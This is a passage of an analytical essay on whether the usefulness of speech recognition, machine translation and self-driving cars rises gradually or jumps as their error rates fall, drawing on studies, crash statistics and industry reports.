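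Many errors also don't affect the result. The most common mistakes of IBM's system included confusing "was" with "is" and leaving out "it". James Allan, who studies information retrieval, reports that searches of recorded speech lose less than 10% of their effectiveness even when about 40% of the words in the transcripts are wrong. He suggests this is because important words usually occur more than once and related words nearby also help. Short spoken queries lack this repetition, but Crestani found in *Word recognition errors and relevance feedback in spoken query processing* that ordinary search methods coped well with errors there too.

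The best test of whether usefulness collapses at some error rate comes from DARPA Communicator, an American defence research programme in which paid users planned trips by talking to a computer over the phone. Sanders, Le and Garofolo (2002), in *Effects of Word Error Rate in the DARPA Communicator Data During 2000*, compared eight systems over two years and asked whether success would "go off a cliff" above some word error rate. They expected that it would, but the decline was roughly linear. Each ten-point rise in word error rate reduced the share of completed tasks by about nine percentage points in 2000 and seven in 2001. Most calls succeeded at word error rates of up to 50%, although by the compounding formula only 3% of five-word answers would be fully correct at that rate.

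Conversation makes this possible because the system can ask again and the caller can rephrase. Sanders and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in 2001 to better strategies for completing the task despite errors. Practice may also have helped, since callers in 2001 used the same system repeatedly, while those in 2000 called each system once. Word error rate explained only about 12% of the variation in success between calls. Even among calls with the same average error rate, some systems did better than others. The researchers attributed this largely to how well each system handled the dialogue.

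The straight line averages easy and hard tasks, so it could hide steep falls on particular ones. But the benefit to an airline that answers thousands of different calls depends on the average, and these data suggest that benefit would grow steadily as recognition improved.

People reading transcripts show the same pattern. In *The effect of speech recognition accuracy rates on the usefulness and usability*, Munteanu, Baecker and colleagues (2006) asked 48 people to answer questions about recorded lectures with a perfect transcript, one with 25% word errors, one with 45%, or no transcript. *Measuring the acceptable word error rate of machine-generated webcast transcripts* (2006) describes the recogniser they built to produce realistic errors at any chosen rate. Participants' performance and their opinion of the transcripts both worsened linearly as errors increased. Transcripts with 45% errors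 were unsatisfactory, but the researchers judged 25% or less acceptable. Three error rates are too few to rule out a threshold between them. At 25%, the formula leaves only 6% of ten-word passages without an error, yet people still found the transcripts useful. They could skim for the right part of the lecture and then listen to it.

### Does 99% accuracy change everything?

In CIO's *Future of mobile, IoT driven by speech recognition*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, argued that people would go from barely using speech recognition to using it all the time as it improved. He called one wrong word in 20 "really annoying" and said that "99 per cent is a game changer". The table above gives his view some support. Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% cuts the share of ten-word requests with an error from 40% to 10%, but most 100-word messages still contain an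 error at 99%.

*Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues, 2016), which Ng co-wrote, suggests that speech recognition was already worth using at about 95% accuracy. In the experiment, 48 students copied short phrases on an iPhone by typing and by speaking to Baidu's recogniser. The recogniser initially got 4.4% of English characters wrong, but even with the time for corrections, students entered 153 words per minute by voice, compared with 52 by keyboard. In Mandarin, it initially got 9.9% of characters wrong, and students entered 123 words per minute by voice, compared with 43 by keyboard.

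Without corrections, English input would have reached 179 words per minute, only 17% faster than it was. Mandarin input would have been 50% faster. For short English messages, then, most of the possible gain in speed came before accuracy reached 99%.

The conditions were close to ideal. The students sat in a quiet room, copied phrases without punctuation and didn't have to think of what to say. Timing started when they began to speak, so it left out the second or two that many of them waited first. Two of the researchers had worked for Baidu during the study. Ng was also talking about people's willingness to use something, which a speed test doesn't measure.

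Longer texts leave more room for improvement because errors are harder to find. Suppose someone dictates 1,000 words at 179 words per minute and needs ten seconds to find and fix each error. At a word error rate of 23%, this takes 44 minutes, compared with 19 minutes to type the text on a phone at the students' speed. At 8%, dictation takes about as long as typing. At 5%, it takes 14 minutes, and at 1% it takes seven. Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% more than doubles the time saved, but each percentage point contributes the same 100 seconds. Dictation starts to save time at about 92% accuracy, and there is no second threshold at 99%.

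Ng's claim is strongest for text that must be publishable. In *When Will Speech-Recognition Software Finally Be Good Enough* (Scientific American, 2020), the audio producer Wade Roush wrote that correcting a 94% accurate transcript can take almost as long as typing it from scratch, and that he wanted only one or two more percentage points of accuracy.

IBM's transcribers had a similar problem. Their first pass took 12 to 14 times as long as the recording and left 5–9% of words wrong. A checker spent about twice the length of the recording on each transcript, but removed at most about a tenth of the errors. A quick check misses most mistakes, and a thorough one means listening to everything again, however few mistakes there are. The work therefore falls sharply once a transcript is good enough to publish unchecked, as it does at Infante's translation firm.

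### Why people started talking to machines

Apple introduced its voice assistant Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, before Google had moved its voice search to neural networks. Amazon followed in November 2014 with the Echo, a loudspeaker that people control by voice. Mobile ID World's *Google Reaches Human Parity in Speech Recognition* describes a report by the investor Mary Meeker that put voice at 20% of mobile searches by 2016 and set the threshold for human accuracy at 95%. Google's stated error rate was about 8% at the time, and Google did not announce that it had reached 95% accuracy until May 2017. People clearly began using voice search before it was 95% accurate, let alone 99%, but one figure can't show whether its use had grown gradually or suddenly.

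This is as expected from the table, since searches are short and a mistake wastes only a few seconds. Commands such as setting a timer are also short, and they are easier to recognise because the set of possible commands is limited, just as a dictionary helps a machine read handwriting by limiting the possible words.

Along with better recognition, smartphones contributed to the change by making errors easier to correct and giving people a microphone they always carried. Ruan and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which people copying text managed 13.6 words per minute by voice and 32.5 with a keyboard and mouse. In another early study, seven of eight new users had given up on speech recognition after six months. One difficulty was that people corrected errors by voice, and the software could get the corrections wrong too. Smartphone users can correct errors on the touchscreen instead, and the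 students in the 2016 experiment spent 86% of their correction time using the keyboard.

Accuracy also depends on the microphone and the surroundings. An earlier study of people entering data on the move found that speech recognition got 33–44% of their input wrong. Ng said he would not even try to dictate a text message in a noisy car. An average accuracy of 95% may combine excellent results in a quiet bedroom with useless ones on a busy street. As recognisers and microphones improve, voice input becomes practical in more places.

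For transcripts, price and speed may have mattered more than accuracy. Roush complained that accuracy had hardly improved in the four years since Microsoft's announcement, yet he used automatic transcription every day. The services returned a transcript within minutes, and their prices kept falling.

Assistants also fail at requests they have transcribed correctly. If an assistant can carry out only half of the requests it transcribes correctly, the formula shows that cutting the word error rate from 4.9% to 1% raises its success rate on ten-word requests from 30% to 45%, and perfect transcription would raise it only to 50%. Microsoft called the move from recognising speech to understanding it the next major frontier. Google gave no new accuracy figure at its 2018 or 2019 developer conferences, and the columnist at VentureBeat welcomed its emphasis on recognition that was "good enough" and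 ran on the phone itself. Assistants built on language models can attempt a much wider range of requests, which could make voice far more useful even if speech recognition doesn't improve.

Even error-free speech recognition would leave some obstacles to voice input. People may not want others to overhear a private message. One researcher cited by Ruan and colleagues argues that speaking uses some of the same mental resources as solving problems, which makes composing a text aloud harder than typing it.

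## Machine translation and when it became useful

Machine translation has three main uses: giving a reader the gist of a text, giving a professional translator a draft to correct, and producing text that is released unchecked. These uses tolerate very different error rates. A tourist reading a translated menu only needs to know roughly what the dishes are, but a publisher needs every sentence of a novel to be right.

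The acceptable error rate also depends on the number of readers, because an agency pays a translator once, but every additional reader of a bad translation loses time. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which advised the American government on machine translation, compared the costs of human translation and unedited machine output. According to the translation company Pangeanic, ALPAC assumed that people took twice as long to read the machine output, and concluded that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers.

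Stakes also matter, even within one firm. Badeka's *Types of Content at eBay* describes how the online marketplace used human translators for its own text and machine translation for user-written listings.

### What BLEU and human ratings measure

BLEU, the standard automatic score since 2002, measures how much a translation overlaps with a human reference translation. It uses four proportions: the shares of the translation's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words that also occur in the reference. The score, on a scale from 0 to 100, is

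BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ to p₄ are the four proportions. B is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score.

Suppose the reference is "the flight was cancelled because of snow". The translation "the flight was not cancelled because of snow" has the opposite meaning but gets a BLEU score of 50, because it shares 7 of its 8 words, 5 of 7 word pairs, 3 of 6 three-word runs and 1 of 5 four-word runs. "Snow led to the cancellation of the flight" is correct but scores zero, because it has no three-word run in common with the reference. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, which makes such extremes less likely, but the difficulty remains that a sentence may have many correct translations, as eBay's *Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* points out.

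Human ratings avoid this problem but are slow, expensive and subjective. The best-known ones come from WMT, an annual conference at which developers compare their systems on new texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used for most languages. Professional translators marked each error in a passage as minor or major, then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. Raters often disagreed. The correlation between their scores on the same passages was only 0.23 for English to Chinese, though 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic.

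Literary texts received the highest scores, which surprised the organisers. One reason may be that they had picked especially difficult texts for most other categories but not for literature. Another is that raters who look for errors may give high marks to an error-free translation even if it loses the author's voice.

Neither method directly measures usefulness, because the same mistake can be harmless in a chat message and expensive in a contract. Developers can also train a system to do well on automatic scores without making it better for readers. At WMT in 2025, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on a combination of newer automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human raters gave its Egyptian Arabic translations 3.2 points out of 100. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that its automatic and human rankings differed so much because its developers had used similar automatic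 scores to train it.

### ALPAC and the weather bulletins

Machine translation seemed close to success in 1954, when a system built by Georgetown University and IBM produced readable English from simple, selected Russian sentences. Ten years later, systems translating ordinary scientific articles produced worse English. The National Academies' *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of the ALPAC report, describes unedited output as mostly decipherable but slow and painful to read, and sometimes wrong.

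It cites a test in which people read Russian documents in three English versions. The table shows how much worse they did than readers of a human translation.

| | Reading speed | Accuracy | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | −21% | −10% | −29% |
| Physics, corrected by an editor | −11% | −3% | −13% |
| Earth sciences, raw machine output | −21% | −16% | −25% |
| Earth sciences, corrected by an editor | −11% | −5% | −23% |

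These readers were 21% slower, so a text took them about 27% longer to read, not the 100% longer that ALPAC assumed. If the extra reading time were the only drawback, ALPAC's break-even would rise from 20 readers to about 75. But the readers also understood less, and in the earth sciences, correcting the output hardly improved their comprehension. So raw output may already have been good enough for a specialist who wanted to know whether an article was relevant.

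Early machine translation was not good enough to use as a draft. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the output, which took slightly longer and cost more than translating from scratch. ALPAC saw no prospect of practical improvement and no pressing need for machine translation. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the committee's report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years.

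Yet by 1977 the Canadian government was publishing machine translations that nobody had checked. Its Météo system translated English weather forecasts into French. According to *The METEO System* (Thouin, 1982), the forecasts used a small vocabulary, a telegraphic style and a fixed format. If a sentence contained an unknown word or an ambiguous construction, Météo rejected it and a translator did it by hand, much as a typist handled addresses that the Postal Service's machines could not read. Translators did not review the sentences Météo accepted, though Thouin thought they should be able to.

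The weather section had to translate about 18,000 words a day. It gave 11,000 of them to Météo, which translated about 80% of those without help, or roughly half of the section's total output. Computing cost three or four cents a word, a fraction of the price of human translation. The government extended the French service across the country without hiring more staff. Translators also began to stay for years in a repetitive job that few had previously kept for more than six months.

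Publishing translations without checks is the most demanding of the three uses, but in this narrow field it was worthwhile long before machines could produce good drafts of general text. Météo's success did not automatically extend to other text. The system was not designed for ice warnings or general weather summaries, and Thouin judged that further work on rare sentences would not be worth the cost.

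### Free translation and the eBay upgrade

Google launched its free translation service in 2006. It used statistical translation, in which software learns from large collections of translated text instead of following rules that linguists have written. Most people who used it to read a foreign web page would never have paid a translator, so the service only had to be better than no translation, which is the lower of the two break-even points for handing over a task.

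The best evidence of what better translation is worth comes from eBay. In 2014 it replaced Microsoft's Bing Translator with its own system for buyers in Latin America who searched American listings in Spanish. According to ChannelX, a trade publication, the change affected only search queries and listing titles, not other text such as product categories.

The improvement in quality was moderate. ChannelX reports that BLEU rose from 41.0 to 45.2. In a separate test, three experts judged translated titles, and the share rated acceptable rose from 82% to 90%, according to Dizikes in *When machine learning packs an economic punch*. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu compared trade before and after the change in *Does machine translation affect international trade?* and estimated that the new system increased exports on the platform by 10.9%. In their model, a 26% reduction in the distances between countries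 would have had the same effect.

A marketing campaign or a change in the economy could also have raised sales at that time. But the effect grew by 1.06% for each additional word in the title, which is the strongest evidence against these explanations. A general rise in demand would not obviously increase sales more for items with longer titles, but better translation should. Suppose that titles have ten words on average and that a single wrong word makes a title unacceptable. The experts' figures then imply that the error rate per word fell from about 2% to 1%. The share of acceptable titles would rise from 92% to 96% for four-word titles, but from 67% to 81% for twenty-word titles.

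Exports rose about as much as the number of acceptable titles, which increased by 9.8%. This looks more like a proportional gain than the crossing of a threshold, although a single upgrade can't show the shape of the whole curve. The gain came quickly, though, because eBay changed systems in one step. Brynjolfsson told Dizikes that the upgrade also needed few other changes, and warned against expecting equally fast effects from AI in firms that must first reorganise their work.

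### Claims of parity with human translators

In 2016 Google began replacing its statistical translation system with a neural network that translates whole sentences. It reported that this reduced translation errors by 60% on average. The figure is based on ratings of isolated, simple sentences, and measures how much the new system narrowed the gap between the old one and human translators. If the number of serious errors had also fallen by 60%, and they were independent, a text that previously had a 10% chance of containing no serious errors would now have a 40% chance. That is a large gain for one change of method, but most such texts would still contain at least one serious error.

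Microsoft researchers claimed in 2018 that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English, based on ratings of sentences judged one at a time. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to compare the system's output with human translations, both as single sentences and as whole documents. The translators preferred the human versions more strongly when they read whole documents.

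Compounding alone does not explain this result, because two translators who make equally many independent errors per sentence should also produce equally good documents. But some errors show up only across sentences, as when a name changes spelling halfway through an article or a pronoun refers to the wrong person. A test on single sentences misses these errors, however many sentences it includes.

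By 2025 WMT was giving systems whole documents to translate, and language models had become the strongest competitors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people rated, and in 10 of those it matched or beat the human translation. Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of the 15 pairs that included one. Kocmi and colleagues caution that the human translations, though done by professionals, had not necessarily been edited the way a published book or a sworn translation would be.

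Even so, a system can match such a translator and still make too many errors for unchecked use. In English to Japanese, one of the easier pairs, raters found an average of 0.2 major errors per passage across all the systems they assessed. The English passages averaged about 110 words, so a document ten times as long would contain about two major errors. If errors occurred independently, only about 14% of such documents would have none. The best systems do better than this average, but even they often scored below 90 out of 100 on individual passages. At least one system scored above 90 on most passages, but this helps only users who can tell which translation is good.

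An early result from 2026 suggests that people still improve machine translations. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a program that ranked that year's translations. It ranked machine drafts corrected by people first or second in every language pair in which they appeared, while translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13. No human judgements support this ranking, and the case of Shy-hunyuan-MT is a reason to treat it with some suspicion.

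### Drafts, speed and jobs

Between the 1960s and 2010, correcting a machine's draft went from slightly slower than ordinary translation to much faster. Mirko Plitt and François Masselot (2010) tested a statistical system at the software company Autodesk and found that translators who corrected its drafts worked 74% faster on average than those who translated from scratch. Machine drafts therefore start to save translators time well before they are safe to publish unchecked.

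Past that point, the gain seems to grow steadily. Ali Merali (2024) had professional translators work with language models of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model reduced the time per task by about 12%. This is consistent with translators spending a little less time on each text as errors decrease. The relation could still stop holding once a client no longer wants the text checked, as at Infante's translation firm, but a study of translators correcting drafts can't show that.

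Machine translation has so far affected employment gradually. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American regions and found that employment of translators grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. Each additional percentage point of use was associated with about 0.7 percentage points less growth. They estimate that employers would otherwise have created about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023, a loss that people notice much less than dismissals. The estimate assumes the regions were otherwise comparable, and most of the period came before language models.

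### Many small thresholds

None of this evidence shows a sudden rise in usefulness across a whole category of use. Machine translation could already convey the gist of a text in the 1960s, though poorly, and it improved for decades. The launch of free web translation probably came closest to a jump, but it suddenly changed price and access rather than accuracy. Translators' speed rose gradually as machine drafts improved.

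Publishing machine translations unchecked spread from one kind of text to another, starting where errors were rare, as in weather forecasts in 1977, or did little harm, as in shop listings. Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Yero Salazar and colleagues (2025) describe a system at the retailer Walmart that translates millions of listings a day and leaves more than 99% of brand names and similar terms intact. At exactly 99%, and with five such terms in each listing, about 49,000 listings in every million would contain at least one damaged term. A shop may accept that error rate, but a drug manufacturer could not accept it in dosage instructions.

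Each combination of language, type of text and use has its own break-even point. An individual customer may switch to machine translation overnight, but total use can grow smoothly because these points vary so much. The differences between languages alone are large. At WMT in 2025, the best English-to-Japanese system averaged 91 points out of 100, but the best system from English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, averaged 11.5. Even allowing for differences between raters, Maasai translation was close to useless. English to Bhojpuri, another pair new to the contest that year, reached 94.5. If a developer collected enough Maasai text to produce similar results in its next release, Maasai speakers would get in one day an improvement that took decades for the major languages.

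## Self-driving cars: disengagements and the removal of the driver

A self-driving car's mistake in traffic may kill someone, which is far worse than a damaged brand name in a shop's translated listing. Companies have therefore tested these cars for years with a safety driver, an employee who sits at the wheel and takes over when something goes wrong. A robotaxi (a self-driving taxi) with a safety driver needs as much labour as an ordinary taxi, even if the driver goes months without taking over. Nearly all of the saving comes when companies remove the driver, so robotaxis are a good place to look for a jump in usefulness.

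### Miles per disengagement

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (California Department of Motor Vehicles, 2026) describes these as incidents in which the safety driver took control because of a technology failure or another concern. The table gives approximate test miles per disengagement from the annual filings of Waymo, which began as a Google project, and Cruise, which belonged to General Motors.

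| Reporting year | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,200 | – |
| 2016 | 5,100 | – |
| 2017 | 5,600 | 1,250 |
| 2018 | 11,200 | 5,200 |
| 2019 | 13,200 | 12,200 |
| 2020 | 29,900 | 28,500 |
| 2021 | 8,000 | 41,700 |
| 2022 | 17,000 | 95,900 |

Waymo's average number of miles per disengagement grew about 24-fold between 2015 and 2020, doubling about every 13 months. It fell by almost three quarters the next year, though the cars had probably not got worse. Waymo's test mileage in California nearly quadrupled that year as the company prepared to carry passengers in San Francisco, where driving is much harder than in the suburbs.

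By 2022 Cruise's figure was more than five times Waymo's. A year later Cruise had lost its permits and Waymo was expanding. The department warns that the reports are not meant for comparing companies, which choose where they test and have some discretion over which takeovers they report.

Most takeovers prevent nothing serious. In its first report, Google counted 341 disengagements. In 272 of them the technology had failed in some way, and in the other 69 the test driver took over for safety. Engineers replayed those 69 in a simulator and found that the car would have hit something in only 13.

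The requirement also never covered cars with a deployment permit, which companies need for a full commercial service, so the reports left out the cars whose reliability mattered most to the public.

California dropped disengagement reports in rules it approved in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). According to the DMV's statement of reasons, the old system had led companies to report too many routine takeovers that had nothing to do with safety. Depending on the permit, companies must now report collisions, miles driven, traffic violations, system failures that affect driving, and cases where a car gets stuck (Inside Global Tech). Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to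 respond.

### The human benchmark

The earlier estimate that human drivers make one fatal mistake in ten billion decisions is based on a rate of about one death per 100 million miles on American roads. Waymo's rides in California averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At the national rate, there would be one death in about 24 million rides of that length.

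*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were at least this safe, using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/f rule, 95% confidence requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

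Waymo's cars had driven more than 300 million miles by October 2026, according to *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026). But in January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles, including an empty Waymo stopped at a traffic light, and one person died. The Waymo was not to blame, but the national death rate counts deaths regardless of fault. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two.

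Less severe outcomes provide evidence much sooner. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a serious or fatal injury per million miles. Self-driving cars would need to drive only about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that they do at least as well.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in five metropolitan areas. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles there without a human driver. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

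| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals are approximate and treat the human rate as exact. The first interval is wide because the percentages imply only three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers.

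Waymo's own researchers did this analysis, but they and their colleagues have also published peer-reviewed versions. Over 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. A later paper on 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

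Crash rates depend on mileage figures that the company supplies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids these figures by comparing the mix of crash types. Its results are consistent with the large reduction that Waymo's researchers found at intersections, but this method can't show how often the cars crash.

A second objection concerns the human crash rate. Many people don't report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are missing from the records and raises the human rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

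The choice of city matters more. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but in Los Angeles they had only 65% fewer. San Francisco accounts for less than a third of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, so the overall result depends heavily on how accurately Waymo has estimated the human crash rate there.

The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that compared Waymo with a stricter baseline, vehicles with modern driver-assistance systems. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, a limitation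 that none of these methods removes.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers on the streets where they operate, but not yet enough to say the same about deaths or about roads the cars have not driven on.

### What the safety driver costs

In 2020, Waymo's cars drove 29,900 miles per disengagement. At 15 miles per hour, a plausible average for a city taxi, that is about 2,000 hours of driving, or roughly a year of full-time work. At the same speed in 2015, a driver would have had to take over about every 80 hours. Takeovers had become 24 times rarer, but a car with a safety driver still needed that driver for every hour on the road.

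Suppose the driver costs $30 an hour, or $2 per mile. With 17,000 miles between disengagements, the company pays $34,000 in wages per disengagement. If only a small share of disengagements would have ended in a crash, removing the driver and paying for the damage would often be cheaper.

Even fatal crashes don't change this calculation much. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, which comes to 13 cents per mile at the death rate for human drivers. Removing the driver would save a company enough in wages to cover the cost of deaths even at 15 times that rate. Regulators and the public would never accept that many deaths, so the safety standard determines when the driver leaves. As in the earlier example of a check required by law, the driver stays longer than the firm's own costs would justify, and the gain per mile jumps when the driver leaves.

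### Remote assistance

When a Waymo car can't determine how to proceed, it can stop and request help from an employee in an operations centre. The employee might tell it which lane to take or draw a path for it, according to strangecosmos. Karpathy argued in October 2025 that robotaxi companies had moved human workers out of passengers' sight but had not really eliminated them, though he said he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo's system.

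Data from the California Public Utilities Commission now make it possible to estimate how much of the driver's work has moved to remote staff. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 per 100 rides or one every 206 miles. If each stop takes an employee three minutes, the stops add up to about 88 hours of work a day. At 15 miles per hour, people would need about 24,000 hours a day to drive the same distance. Waymo needs more staff than those 88 hours would require, because some employees wait for calls and others clean, charge and recover cars. The count may also leave out help that the cars receive while moving. But even ten times as much remote work would take less than 4% of the driving time it replaced.

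This is the reject option that banks and post offices used for reading handwriting. A car can drive without supervision long before it can handle every situation, provided it recognises the difficult ones and can wait safely for a person to answer. The amount of human work then depends on the number of difficult situations, whereas a safety driver has to be paid for every hour of driving.

Cruise had made much less progress in this respect. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that the company employed about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, and that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise's definition of an intervention probably differed from California's definition of a stop, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But with 1.5 workers per vehicle, removing the driver does not necessarily save labour, and this problem was not visible in Cruise's disengagement figures.

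### Failures shared by a whole fleet

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles. General Motors ended Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

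The suspension made the cars useless, although their average reliability had not changed that day. A taxi company can dismiss one dangerous driver and keep the others, but a robotaxi company cannot, because every car in its fleet runs the same software.

Waymo has had milder versions of the same problem. In December 2023 two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, because both mispredicted how it would move while being towed. Waymo later recalled the software on 444 vehicles. It issued further recalls after a car hit a telephone pole, after minor collisions with gates and chains, and, in December 2025, after cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo usually carries out a recall by updating the software, so it can fix the whole fleet as quickly as a fault can affect it.

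Remote assistance can fail in the same way if many cars need help at once. When a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections and sent requests for confirmation that they could proceed. Waymo said the surge in requests caused delays, and it suspended the service. A staff large enough to handle one stop every 206 miles under normal conditions may be far too small during such an outage.

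In 2026 Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months and resumed it at the end of July. Its weekly rides in California fell from about 315,000 in June to an average of 288,000 in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September. Hubbard notes that the dip coincides with the freeway pause, though this doesn't prove the pause caused it.

### Tesla removes its monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor employed by Tesla in each car. In January 2026 it announced rides with no monitor in the car. But SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* reported that videos from passengers suggested the monitors were now following the robotaxi in a second car. If so, Tesla had not saved any labour and had to pay for an extra car.

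Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that by August the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously. On September 3 Tesla began commercial rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the car (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)).

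The driverless mileage Tesla claimed then doubled about three times in twelve weeks. The company claimed 380,000 miles in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), over a million by September 3 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*), and 3.11 million without an injury by mid-October (AutoGuide, *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*).

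At the human rate that Waymo uses for Austin, drivers would have about ten injury crashes in 3.11 million miles. If Tesla's count of zero injury crashes is complete, it is good evidence that Tesla's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do. But the human rate may be much too high for comparison, because Tesla keeps the cars mostly on slow streets within small areas. In the 43 robotaxi crashes Tesla has reported to the regulator, the median speed beforehand was 1 mile per hour. The record also doesn't show that Tesla has caught up with Waymo, because a fleet with Waymo's injury rate would have about a 12% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. The record provides almost no evidence about serious injuries, because human drivers would be expected to have only about half a crash of that kind over the same distance.

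Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than its mileage and that remote operators intervened in five of the reported cases. The first claim is hard to check from the public figures. The 43 crashes include some with a monitor in the car, but the 3.11 million miles exclude trips with a monitor, so dividing one by the other does not give a meaningful crash rate.

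### Whether usefulness jumped

If each improvement in safety made robotaxis a little more useful, Waymo's service should grow in step with improvements in its crash record. The table compares the two at the nearest available dates.

| Period | Paid rides per week | Metropolitan areas | Vehicles | Injury crashes compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10,000 (May) | 2 | About 440 (early 2024) | 80% fewer |
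| Mid-2025 | 250,000 (April) | 5 | About 2,000 | 80% fewer |
| Early 2026 | More than 400,000 | 6 | About 3,100 | 82% fewer |
| Autumn 2026 | 357,000 in California alone | 15 | Not published | 82% fewer (to June) |

The mid-2025 crash figure comes from eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025), and the early 2026 figure comes from a Waymo update. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, gives the 2026 city counts and the early 2026 ride count, and Hubbard gives the autumn ride count. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, notes that Waymo keeps its exact fleet size secret. The earlier vehicle counts come partly from recall notices.

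Rides grew about 40-fold between 2023 and early 2026, while the reduction in injury crashes barely changed. The cars may have improved more than the last column shows, because Waymo was moving into new areas and each figure includes all the earlier miles. Still, the record fits a threshold better than a steady relation between safety and use. Once the cars were safe enough to run without a driver, Waymo could expand by adding cars and cities.

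Nationally, however, use did not jump. Waymo first offered driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and three years later it was giving only about 10,000 paid rides a week. Rides then doubled about every five months until April 2025 and grew more slowly after that. eWeek suggested Waymo might reach a million rides a week by early 2026 if the earlier pace continued, but the actual number was about 400,000. Waymo gave 50% more rides in California in September 2026 than a year before.

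Waymo's service spreads gradually because the company has to map each new area, get permission where the state requires it, build depots and buy cars. Tampa residents gained the service on a single day, September 1, 2026, but this was a small change nationally because Tampa is one city among many.

Removing the driver did not make the business profitable. Hong reports that Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and several other businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier it had lost $1.43 billion. The accounts don't show how much of the loss comes from running the cars and how much from expansion and research.

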